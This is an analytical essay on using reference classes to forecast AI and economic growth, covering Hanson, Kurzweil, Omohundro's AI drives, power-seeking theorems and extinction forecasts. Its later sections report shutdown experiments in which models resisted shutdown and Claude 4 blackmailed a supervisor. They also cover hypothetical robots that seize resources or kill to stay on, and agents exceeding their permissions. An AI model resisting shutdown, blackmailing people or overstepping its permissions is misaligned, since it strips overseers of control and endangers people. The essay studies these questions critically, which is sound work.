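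Hanson also names something that would count against his grouping. Many people have suggested that a revolution in human behaviour, comparable in importance to farming, took place about 50,000 years ago. His model instead predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, and he thinks recent archaeological findings support this.

### Kurzweil's narrow and wide groupings

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* proposes a "law of accelerating returns". It covers two groups of very different size, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

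The narrow group consists of exponential trends in computing. The best known is Moore's law, which has continued through several complete changes of technology. Forecasters now extend similar curves for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* puts Moore's law in a broader class, long-lasting exponential growth, and uses the many examples in that class to argue that we should expect at least exponential progress by default. But we can't use examples picked because they lasted to estimate how often exponential growth lasts.

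Kurzweil uses a wide reference class that treats biological evolution, technology and computing as one process. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the historical assumptions behind forecasts of transformative AI, describes how he derives a single curve from it. In his account, any one technology grows quickly and then levels off, tracing an S-curve. Before it stalls, a successor takes over and climbs more steeply, and the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil runs this curve from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through living things and brains, to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

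The historian Henry Adams had tried something similar a century before, when he applied the shape of a measured trend to things that nobody had measured. He started with the doubling rate of coal extraction, turned it into a general "Law of Acceleration", and later extended the law to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Theodore Modis, a researcher who supplied much of the data for one of Kurzweil's later books, accepts the long view of history but thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are almost impossible to tell apart early on, as when one quantity doubles every year from 1 and another starts the same way but can't go above 1,000.

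| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

By year 5 the gap is smaller than the error in most historical data. Kurzweil replies, correctly, that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off, but the forecast depends on that timing. Modis has also had trouble predicting ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 percent, a figure he called notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising.

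### The counterfactual resiliency test

Hanson and Kurzweil both extend a pattern without fully explaining what causes it, which makes the pattern hard to test. One critic says that the changes have nothing in common, the forecaster says that they obviously do, and the discussion stops there. Armstrong's counterfactual resiliency test is an attempt to get past this by bringing in what we know about history. It works as follows:

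1. Write down the pattern's inputs, what it forecasts from them, and the outcome that it is supposed to forecast.
2. Imagine a plausible history in which the inputs are different but the outcome is the same. The pattern now gives a different forecast, which is wrong.
3. Go back to the real inputs and imagine a plausible history in which only the outcome is different. The pattern gives the same forecast as before, which is now wrong.
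4. If either history holds up, give up the pattern, give up the belief about history that made the alternative seem plausible, or add the assumption that the pattern was relying on.

Armstrong illustrates the test with a deliberately silly rule, that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. Someone like Luther could have appeared in 1217 and been burned at the stake, with little effect on the rest of European history, yet the rule would have predicted Western dominance by 1617. Or Luther could have published in 1517 and an asteroid could then have destroyed Europe. A defender will reply that the rule obviously assumed printing presses, literate readers and no asteroids, which states those assumptions for the first time and lets people argue about them.

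Armstrong and colleagues think Hanson's model fails, because the record of growth could have been different without a thinking machine being any easier or harder to build. Climate or geography could have delayed farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun an industrial revolution, probably a slower one, and Europe might have had little coal.

How much Hanson's forecast changes depends on which part of the record changes. If poorer crops had lengthened the farming doubling time from 909 years to 2,000, the two jumps would have been 112-fold and 317-fold, and the next doubling time would be between one and three weeks, much as before. But if scarce coal had kept the industrial doubling time at 30 years, the jump into industry would have been only 30-fold, and the next doubling time would be between six weeks and a year.

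The reverse change is a bigger problem for Hanson, who thinks the most likely cause of a new mode is the copying of human brains in software. Armstrong suggests that if people had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and scan, and copies might have been running in the 1960s or 1970s. A more delicate brain might have delayed copying for centuries. The growth rates of hunters and farmers would have been the same in every case. Hanson could answer that his model predicts a faster mode but not its cause. However, he also argues in IEEE Spectrum that hardly anything except a replacement for human labour could start one.

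Kurzweil's wide law is harder to defend because it covers the whole history of life. An asteroid or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have prevented the Renaissance. Anyone who believes that the law fixed the pace of evolution and human history has to reject much of biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who had endorsed the law, and they recommend reading it as a literary device.

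Moore's law is much harder to break. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or engineers had missed a particular chip design, there is no clear reason to think that the trend would have stopped. The best attempt to break it involves politics, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones and the law may therefore hold only in a market economy. Armstrong and colleagues count this as a hidden assumption that the test exposed. The narrow version of Kurzweil's law passes the test for the same reasons.

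Passing this test shows that the trend didn't depend on a few lucky accidents. But it is very little help in predicting when the trend will end, because transistors will run into the same physical limits in nearly every history we can imagine.

### Objections to the test

Readers raised several objections to Armstrong's first account of the test. One thought that it merely counted data points. Luther published his theses once, Hanson has about four cases, and Moore's law has gone through some 25 doublings, so Moore's law naturally looks sturdier. Armstrong replied that Hanson's and Kurzweil's models include Moore's law among their inputs and so have at least as much data. This is true of Kurzweil's model but not of Hanson's. Hanson fits his model to world output and mentions computer hardware only as a sign that very fast growth is possible. Another reader pointed out that Hanson's cases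 are whole periods of growth, or the transitions between them. The objection therefore holds for Hanson, whose result on the test reflects in large part his small number of cases.

A different reader doubted that anyone could move the dates so freely. People hunted and gathered for a couple of million years, then invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. Something may have fixed the timing. The end of the last ice age is the obvious candidate, but the same reader objected that farming began far from the ice and in very different climates. Armstrong accepted that an unknown common cause would make Hanson's model more likely and his own alternative histories less believable. He suggested then weighing the evidence for such a cause against the evidence that Greece or China might have industrialised early.

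Some readers disputed that evidence. One argued that if steam devices, philosophers and mathematicians had been enough, the industrial revolution would have happened in ancient Greece, which had all three. Others stressed Britain's cheap coal and the better metalworking that made steam engines worth building. If they are right, industry couldn't have come much earlier, and Hanson's dates are less accidental than Armstrong supposed.

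These exchanges support a more general complaint that judgements about plausible history are subjective. We can imagine many things that are in fact impossible, and if a critic's alternative history is plausible only because the critic says so, the test proves nothing. Armstrong answered that the critic has to give causal reasons. The defender must then refute those reasons, show that the alternative history isn't really consistent with the model, or abandon the model. This is a fair defence of the test as a way to argue from reasons rather than impressions, though it doesn't produce a score that two people would have to agree on. Armstrong himself called the method currently informal and subjective.

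Armstrong also faced a charge of favouritism. He had asked whether Kurzweil's law would survive an asteroid impact, but only whether Moore's law would survive Intel going bankrupt, though an asteroid would stop Moore's law as well. Armstrong replied that a model has to withstand the kinds of event that occurred in the history it is meant to cover. Kurzweil's law spans hundreds of millions of years of impacts and extinctions, so another one is a fair test. Moore's law has continued through recessions, but its history includes no such catastrophes.

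### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's book also made many predictions for 2009, so his approach can be tested against real outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues split these predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil some leeway on dates. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and the others at least ten each, for a total of 531 assessments.

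| Verdict | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

In total, 42 percent of the assessments rated a prediction true or weakly true. One volunteer supplied almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the figures by only about a percentage point. Armstrong and colleagues call the score impressive because many of the predictions were specific, such as the one that people would be harnessing unused computers on the internet as virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. But nobody measured how well another informed person would have done in 1999, so it is hard to say how impressive the score is.

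Kurzweil commissioned his own reviews, which credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94 percent), or 127 out of 147 (86 percent). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he makes poor use of feedback and that readers should trust his model of computing more than his personal judgement.

The score is evidence for the narrow grouping but not for the wide one. Kurzweil extended several computing trends by ten years and guessed how people would use the results, and he was right often enough to suggest that the trends were worth extending. But ten years is too short to show up on a curve that starts with the Big Bang, and someone who had never heard of the wide law could have made the same predictions from the computing trends.

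### Explanations of long-run growth

Hanson's growth modes belong to a longer line of research. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer extended the figures back a million years and proposed that growth speeds up because more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the world feed more people. David Roodman, who studied the subject for the research funder Open Philanthropy, credits Kremer and Hanson as influences.

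Kremer's account suggests one continuous acceleration, while Hanson sees separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the history of growth can be read either way. The two readings give different reference classes, because a forecaster who follows Hanson has two or three jumps to learn from, while one who follows Kremer can treat every period as a point on the same curve. When Hanson fitted a single accelerating curve to his own data, it reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of about 10 percent. That fit is good, but a modeller who treats every departure from a curve as unexplained error can fit almost any curve to the past, so the model also has to account for the size and duration of the departures.

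Growth hasn't accelerated lately, which is the obvious difficulty for the view that acceleration is continuous. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but he says it is impossible to be sure whether the present one is different. The earlier slowdowns are weak evidence that this one will end the same way, because anyone looking back from the richest period in history will find that all the previous ones ended.

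In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson tries to explain both the acceleration and the pause. Until about 1900, extra output led to more people, whose ideas raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if machines could do people's work, because society could then use extra output to build more workers. Davidson calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output would double in under three years, which is dramatic but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

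This is an argument from shared mechanism. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the result depends on a knife edge. Suppose machines do all the work, and output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K is the stock of machines and computers. If society reinvests a fixed share of output, K grows at a rate proportional to Kᵅ⁻¹. When α is exactly 1, growth is steady. When α is 0.9, a tenfold increase in K cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, and when α is 1.1, it raises the rate by about a quarter. A small difference in α therefore determines whether growth gradually slows or explodes, and we can't learn from a list of past accelerations what α will be in an economy run by machines.

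The objection is less damaging to forecasts of a temporary boom. With α at 0.9, growth eventually slows, but it could be very fast for years before that if people can build machine workers cheaply. Hanson makes a similar case in IEEE Spectrum. Wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise and educate children, and computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows. Someone convinced by this argument hardly needs the growth rates of hunting and farming economies, except as evidence that very large jumps have happened before.

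Davidson also gives an argument for people who distrust every such model. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons we don't fully understand, so we should give some probability to its speeding up again. This is an outside view with a deliberately loose reference class. It is a good reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but it doesn't establish how likely such growth is.

### How far back to look

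Fisher and Severini argue that forecasters who expect AI to transform society and those who doubt it often disagree less about technical matters than about history, including how much of it to consider. Choosing a reference class includes choosing how far back to look, and that choice can reverse the forecast.

| Period | What happened | Forecast if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Recent decades, rich countries | Productivity growth slowed | Slower growth |
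| 1950 to 2003, world | Output grew fairly steadily | Growth at about the same rate |
| Last 7,000 years, world | Doubling time fell from about 900 years to 15 | Faster growth |

A sceptic whose data start in 1950 and an enthusiast whose data start with the first farmers can both say that they are only following the evidence. The later starting point gives better figures and conditions more like our own. But a change that happens once in several thousand years would probably not appear in a seventy-year record, so its absence there is weak evidence against another one.

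Fisher and Severini think the burden of proof is heavier for people who expect transformation. They cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society has to keep doubling its effort to maintain the same rate of progress. One example is Moore's law, the most dependable trend in Kurzweil's class, which engineers sustained with more and more research. A forecaster who extends the curve also assumes that someone will keep paying for that research.

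They go further and say that the debate depends on questions that "may never be fully answerable". This is true of whether the universe has a direction, as Kurzweil believes, but it is too pessimistic about the rest. Volunteers were able to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and Hanson could check his models against the twentieth century. The most important question for Davidson's feedback loop, whether each advance takes more research effort than the one before, can also be partly answered by measurement. If it still does once AI systems do much of the research, the loop is weaker than he supposes. If the effort needed starts to fall, the long slowdown in research productivity will be a poor guide to what comes next.

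## Goal-directed agents as a guide to how advanced AI will behave

Hanson and Kurzweil built their reference classes from periods of history. Two well-known forecasts of danger from AI use a class of agents, meaning things that act to achieve goals. The first is that almost any advanced AI system will resist shutdown, whatever its goal. The second is that machines more intelligent than people will dominate people, as people dominate gorillas. Defenders can say that both forecasts rest on a mechanism and so need no precedents.

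### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He said that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. It will guard its goal, because a future version that also had the goal of playing draughts would play less chess. It will also seek money and computing power to help it play better. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends this reasoning to crime. The robot might rob banks, or kill an engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

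Omohundro expects most systems to keep the goals they have, but he allows a few exceptions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its enemies to deter them. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, under which agents with very different final goals will find the same few subgoals useful.

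### What a utility maximiser is

Omohundro's reasoning applies to expected utility maximisers. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

An expected utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest total.

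Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and that there is a 10 percent chance that an engineer will turn it off today. Resisting would cut that chance to 1 percent but take up time in which the robot could have won 20 games. If each win is worth one unit, the expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for doing nothing and 0.99 × 980, or about 970, for resisting, so the robot resists.

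If the robot's designers subtract 200 units whenever it interferes with the engineer, the expected utility of resisting falls to about 770, and the robot does nothing. But if the chance of shutdown rises to 50 percent, the expected utility of doing nothing is only 500, and the robot resists again. Whether the calculation produces the drive therefore depends on what else the designers put into the utility function and how much weight they gave it. Omohundro accepts this and recommends building systems with cooperative goals.

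Omohundro also gives a reason to expect AI systems to become utility maximisers. According to a theorem in economics, an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to move to a city they prefer, only to end up back where they started. Omohundro expects that a system that can rewrite itself will remove such weaknesses.

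Armstrong and colleagues aren't convinced that an AI system would make itself fully consistent. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely let anyone exploit them repeatedly, so a system with similar habits would have little to gain from full consistency. It might also lose something it cares about, because a utility maximiser sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out, and a system that doesn't fully understand its own values could leave that out. Armstrong and colleagues think Omohundro's case is strongest where competitors are ready to exploit every mistake.

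### The unstated class and the two claims

Armstrong and colleagues find an implicit outside view in Omohundro's argument, which looks purely philosophical. Omohundro groups all utility-maximising agents together and expects them to behave similarly. Most members of this reference class are imaginary, so it has no record from which to take a base rate.

The class also has an unclear boundary. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function. A system that shuts down whenever someone asks, for example, maximises a function that rewards doing so. In this broad sense every AI system belongs to the class, but the members have no behaviour in common. In a narrower sense, a utility maximiser has a simple goal in the outside world and will sacrifice anything else to it. Such a system would probably resist shutdown, but advanced AI systems may not be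 utility maximisers in this sense. If an argument uses the broad sense to include AI and the narrow sense to predict its behaviour, its conclusion about AI is unsupported.

Armstrong and colleagues separate two claims that Omohundro's paper conflates. The weak claim, which they call nearly certain, is that an AI system could develop these drives. It needs no reference class, because one coherent example is enough and the chess robot provides it. The strong claim is that advanced AI systems very probably will develop these drives, which depends on what most such systems will be like. Armstrong and colleagues think this claim requires further assumptions, including that the systems' goals will be simpler than human morality and that the drives will be strong enough to override everything else.

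They test the strong claim on people, who are also goal-directed agents. People aren't expected utility maximisers, except perhaps financial traders at work. Many turn down careers that would give them power, and some have refused on principle to improve their minds, like the Puritan minister John Cotton, who thought learning made people fitter to serve Satan. Omohundro must therefore assume either that advanced AI will have different motives from many people, or that people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

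Nearly everyone tries to stay alive, but this is weak evidence that a machine would reason its way to self-preservation, because evolution gave people a fear of death that doesn't depend on their plans.

Existing chess programs are a more direct counterexample. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. Even the strongest chess program has no move for guarding its power supply, and more computing power wouldn't give it one. So skill at reaching a goal isn't enough to produce the drives. A system must also represent its own shutdown as a possible event and have some way to affect it. The objection is weaker against a language model that reads email and runs commands, because it can read about its own shutdown and act on it.

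Armstrong and colleagues also offer an outside view for taking the danger seriously, with past objections as its reference class. Critics have often objected that the danger has an easy solution, and people who believe in the danger have found flaws in the solution every time, so the next easy solution is probably flawed too. This is a fair reason to distrust a quick fix. But the people who judged these solutions believed in the danger, and a flawed objection to the strong claim doesn't show that the claim is true.

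### Counting possible goals

Some researchers have tried to make the class precise by considering every goal an agent could have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the best-known result, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If we assign values to the ten outcomes at random, shutdown has a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent does better by staying on under nine in ten possible goals.

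Thorstad answers by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 90 states and there are still nine outcomes outside it, going in is the best choice under about 91 percent of random goals. One could reply that any sensible agent would treat the 90 states as nearly identical. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do. This is Venn's problem again, because the base rate depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

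Thorstad also doubts that we can learn about an agent that already has some goals by counting the goals it could have had. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. If we shuffle the values he assigns to the four options, a crime ranks highest in three quarters of the arrangements. But nobody would infer that he came close to being a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

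Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He asks what an expected utility maximiser would do if we knew nothing about its goals and so treated them as random. He proves that on several definitions of power, such an agent is more likely to choose a more powerful position than a less powerful one. But many positions can't be ranked in this way. For instance, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of control:

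| | Rule out one outcome, with the other nine equally likely | Raise one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The figures are expected utilities, with a good outcome worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. An agent satisfied by every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent satisfied by only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. To predict which kind of control a random agent would prefer, we need to know which type of goal is more common. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining almost unlimited power, since such power makes nearly any goal easier to achieve.

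He also says that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Developers choose the training data and reward some behaviour over other behaviour, so they don't pick goals at random. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that even random desires would produce only a bias towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that a bias with a known direction but no known size is "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney responds to the demand for exact probabilities by saying that a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. He is right about that, but the theorems don't establish a 50 percent chance.

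### People and gorillas

The comparison with gorillas appeals to real cases. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species. If AI systems become better at these tasks and don't want to obey, humanity may become the second most powerful "species". The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", according to Shortform's summary of his book *Human Compatible*.

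People who make the comparison usually mention gorillas or chimpanzees and stop there. A neutral membership rule would be "pairs of species that live in the same places, one of them clearly more intelligent". That rule admits many more cases:

| More intelligent | Less intelligent | Does the latter survive? | Who controls its future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Gorillas | Yes, but critically endangered | Mostly humans |
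| Humans | Dogs | Yes, in very large numbers | Mostly humans |
| Humans | Chickens | Yes, in the billions | Humans |
| Humans | Rats | Yes, often against human wishes | Neither entirely |
| Chimpanzees | Baboons | Yes | Neither |

The table's lesson depends on the outcome being forecast. It gives little support to a forecast of extinction, though a fuller list would include species that people have wiped out. It gives more support to Ngo's forecast, loss of control, since chickens are among the most numerous birds on earth but have no control over what happens to them.

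*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the EA Forum, adds mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. It also discusses Bostrom's fable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant. The essay accepts that people may be to AI as the sparrows are to the owl, but notes that many other analogies exist, so the question is how likely each one is.

Humans are also the dominant species in four of the five rows. Those rows are closer to one observation than to four, because whatever is unusual about humans affects all of them. The remaining row suggests that greater intelligence doesn't bring control by itself.

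AI Impacts lists the objection that people probably dominate other animals because they store and share knowledge through culture, not because individuals are clever. The history fits this, since people had modern brains for a very long time before they endangered gorillas. But the objection may not be very reassuring, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can copy what one system has learned into another. AI Impacts also lists the objection that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate them, which shows only that intelligence has to be broad to lead to dominance.

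How people treat other species also depends on what people want. In a short Big Think interview, the speaker says that people haven't conspired against gorillas and simply don't care about them enough. People use the same intelligence to feed dogs and to clear gorillas' forests. Salmon's test would therefore split the class by whether the stronger species has a use for the weaker one or competes with it for land, and we would need to know AI systems' goals before we could place them in either part.

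AI also differs from every member of the class because people design AI systems, train them and decide which to keep, and these choices affect the systems' goals. Gorillas did none of this with people, and only the sparrows in Bostrom's fable try anything similar. By Yudkowsky's rule, the comparison is an analogy and not an outside view. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as an analogy too, calling it "very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as a two-sentence explanation of the risk.

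### Where the mechanism ends and the grouping begins

Defenders can reply that none of this matters, because the examples only illustrate a mechanism. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you can't play once someone turns you off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily. Ngo ends his report by replacing the comparison of species with a series of premises: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, the systems will pursue large-scale goals, and those goals will by default conflict with what people want.

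This is a good defence of part of each argument. If a forecaster knew that a particular system wanted only to win at chess, that it understood what shutdown meant and that it could prevent shutdown, they would have strong grounds for expecting trouble without needing precedents. That forecast would take an inside view. However, Omohundro's sentence is conditional, and the mechanism works only once the condition is true. Nobody can inspect future systems yet, so a forecaster who says they will meet the condition has to put them in a reference class.

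Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For a forecast of catastrophe to be right, AI systems would have to want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

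Ngo supplies more of the missing steps than Omohundro does. He says that training rewards goal-directed behaviour and that existing tools for shaping goals are inadequate. These are causal claims, but the evidence for them comes from past systems, which form another reference class. In one experiment Thorstad cites, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that many such examples involve very simple systems, while a modern language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. The dispute is therefore about whether future systems belong in the same reference class as the key-collecting agent or the language model. Both sides can investigate this question, which they could not do with the comparison to gorillas.

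Armstrong and colleagues suggest a modest use for Omohundro's argument even if the strong claim is false. Economists use supply and demand curves to describe simplified buyers and sellers, then ask how real ones differ. Designers could likewise use the chess robot as a simplified model and explain exactly how their own system differs from it.

### Experiments on shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have had real systems to compare with the chess robot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews the main experiments. In one, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

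The most comprehensive study that Thorstad discusses, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, gave thirteen leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2 percent of the time when the instruction took priority over everything else.

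These results support the weak claim, since some deployed models did resist shutdown in some situations. How far they support the strong claim depends on the reference class. Thorstad counts all thirteen models and concludes that most of the results could be evidence against widespread resistance, with most of the resistance coming from one model. Someone worried about future systems would look at the three most capable models, all of which usually resisted at first. Two of them almost entirely stopped resisting when the researchers told them to comply, but Grok 4 did not. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and newer ones may resist more or less.

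Why the models resisted shutdown matters more than how often they did. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising because the researchers told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. This resembles Omohundro's mechanism, with maths in place of chess. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority.

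The explanations make different predictions. If a model protects itself because its overriding goal is to finish its task, it should treat an order to accept shutdown as another obstacle, and a permanent shutdown as worse than a brief one. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that an intelligent system would treat barriers to improving itself as problems to solve, and a written request is an easy barrier to get around. If the model is merely confused, clearer instructions should be enough to stop it from protecting itself.

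A team at Google DeepMind tried this on three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared completely when the researchers explained how the models should let the shutdown happen, and also when they told the models that the shutdown would erase them and allow a more capable system to replace them. An agent like the chess robot should have resisted most in that second case. Confusion about priorities is a better explanation for these models' behaviour, though it is harder to explain Grok 4's behaviour under fairly clear instructions in the earlier study this way.

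The blackmail looks more like what Omohundro described, since the model acted against the person who planned to turn it off. But the threat alone doesn't show whether the model was protecting a goal or continuing the sort of story that emails about an affair and a deadline suggest. Researchers could help separate these explanations by varying whether the replacement system would pursue the same goal. A model acting only to protect its goal should resist much less when its replacement would pursue that goal too.

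The experiment also weakens one of Thorstad's replies about moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But Claude 4 could presumably also have explained why blackmail is wrong, so a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence that a model will behave well.

Reports of agents exceeding their permissions outside the laboratory need sorting by cause in the same way. Omohundro's account of resources covers an agent that takes extra computing power because it helps with an assigned task, even if the agent makes no attempt to avoid shutdown. It doesn't cover an agent that misunderstands the limits of its job, although the damage may be just as great. A count that mixes the two may help people decide how closely to supervise AI agents, but it doesn't show how many of those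 agents resemble the chess robot.

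## Past technologies as a guide to the risk of human extinction

Many people who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity argue from history rather than from the goals AI systems will have. They point out that people have invented thousands of things without dying out, and that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong. Both statements are true, but they rely on different reference classes, namely past inventions and past predictions of the end of the world.

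### Technologies and predictions of doom

| Reference class | Record so far | What the forecaster has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | None caused human extinction | AI resembles them in whatever let people survive them |
| Predictions of doom | None came true | Warnings about AI resemble them in whatever made them wrong |

The first class concerns AI, and the second concerns people who give warnings. A critic can reject one and keep the other, because poor judgment among the people who warn about AI doesn't make AI any safer.

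Forecasters seldom define the class of technologies they are counting. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, one team wrote that AI was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", without saying which cases it had counted. A reader who commented on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* was more explicit and listed things that have never happened, such as anyone building artificial general intelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. The reader left out nuclear war and engineered pandemics because some people would probably survive them. If nobody has built a technology that could kill everyone, there have been no trials, so the list can't show that such technologies are safe.

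In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that history contains no true singularity, only rapid changes that people eventually learned to govern. The seven events he thinks came closest are writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492), the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Two of these, the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, aren't technologies. Makrehchi writes that states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, but that depends on whose states we mean, since whole peoples in the Americas died out. He expects people to be able to govern the typical effects of AI but leaves open whether they can govern the extreme ones, and he doesn't use the list to dismiss extinction.

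The class of doom predictions is even vaguer. In a later project at the institute, a sceptic accused worried researchers of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" and cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Teams in the tournament mentioned Kurzweil's bold claims and Yudkowsky's record of incorrect predictions. But Kurzweil predicted that advanced AI would come soon and go well, so his missed dates belong with the failed predictions of human-level AI, which are little evidence of how dangerous it will be when it comes.

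### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They estimated the probabilities of various disasters, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons because it wanted participants to persuade one another.

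Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Each participant also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored best. This rewards knowing how other forecasters think, and the institute says there is too little evidence to tell whether people who are good at that also forecast the distant future more accurately.

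Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so the survival of a few remote villages would be enough to prevent it. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

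Forecasters who gave low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 people belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another thought an AI system fighting for control would have no more reason to hunt such people down than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These forecasters also expected governments to regulate AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons, and some doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time.

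Forecasters who gave higher estimates answered that AI could design a pathogen or a weapon nobody has thought of. It might attack first to avoid being shut down, or kill people as a side effect of using the resources they live on. These forecasters expected people to hand over important systems because AI would run them more efficiently. One team wrote that a single careless developer would be enough.

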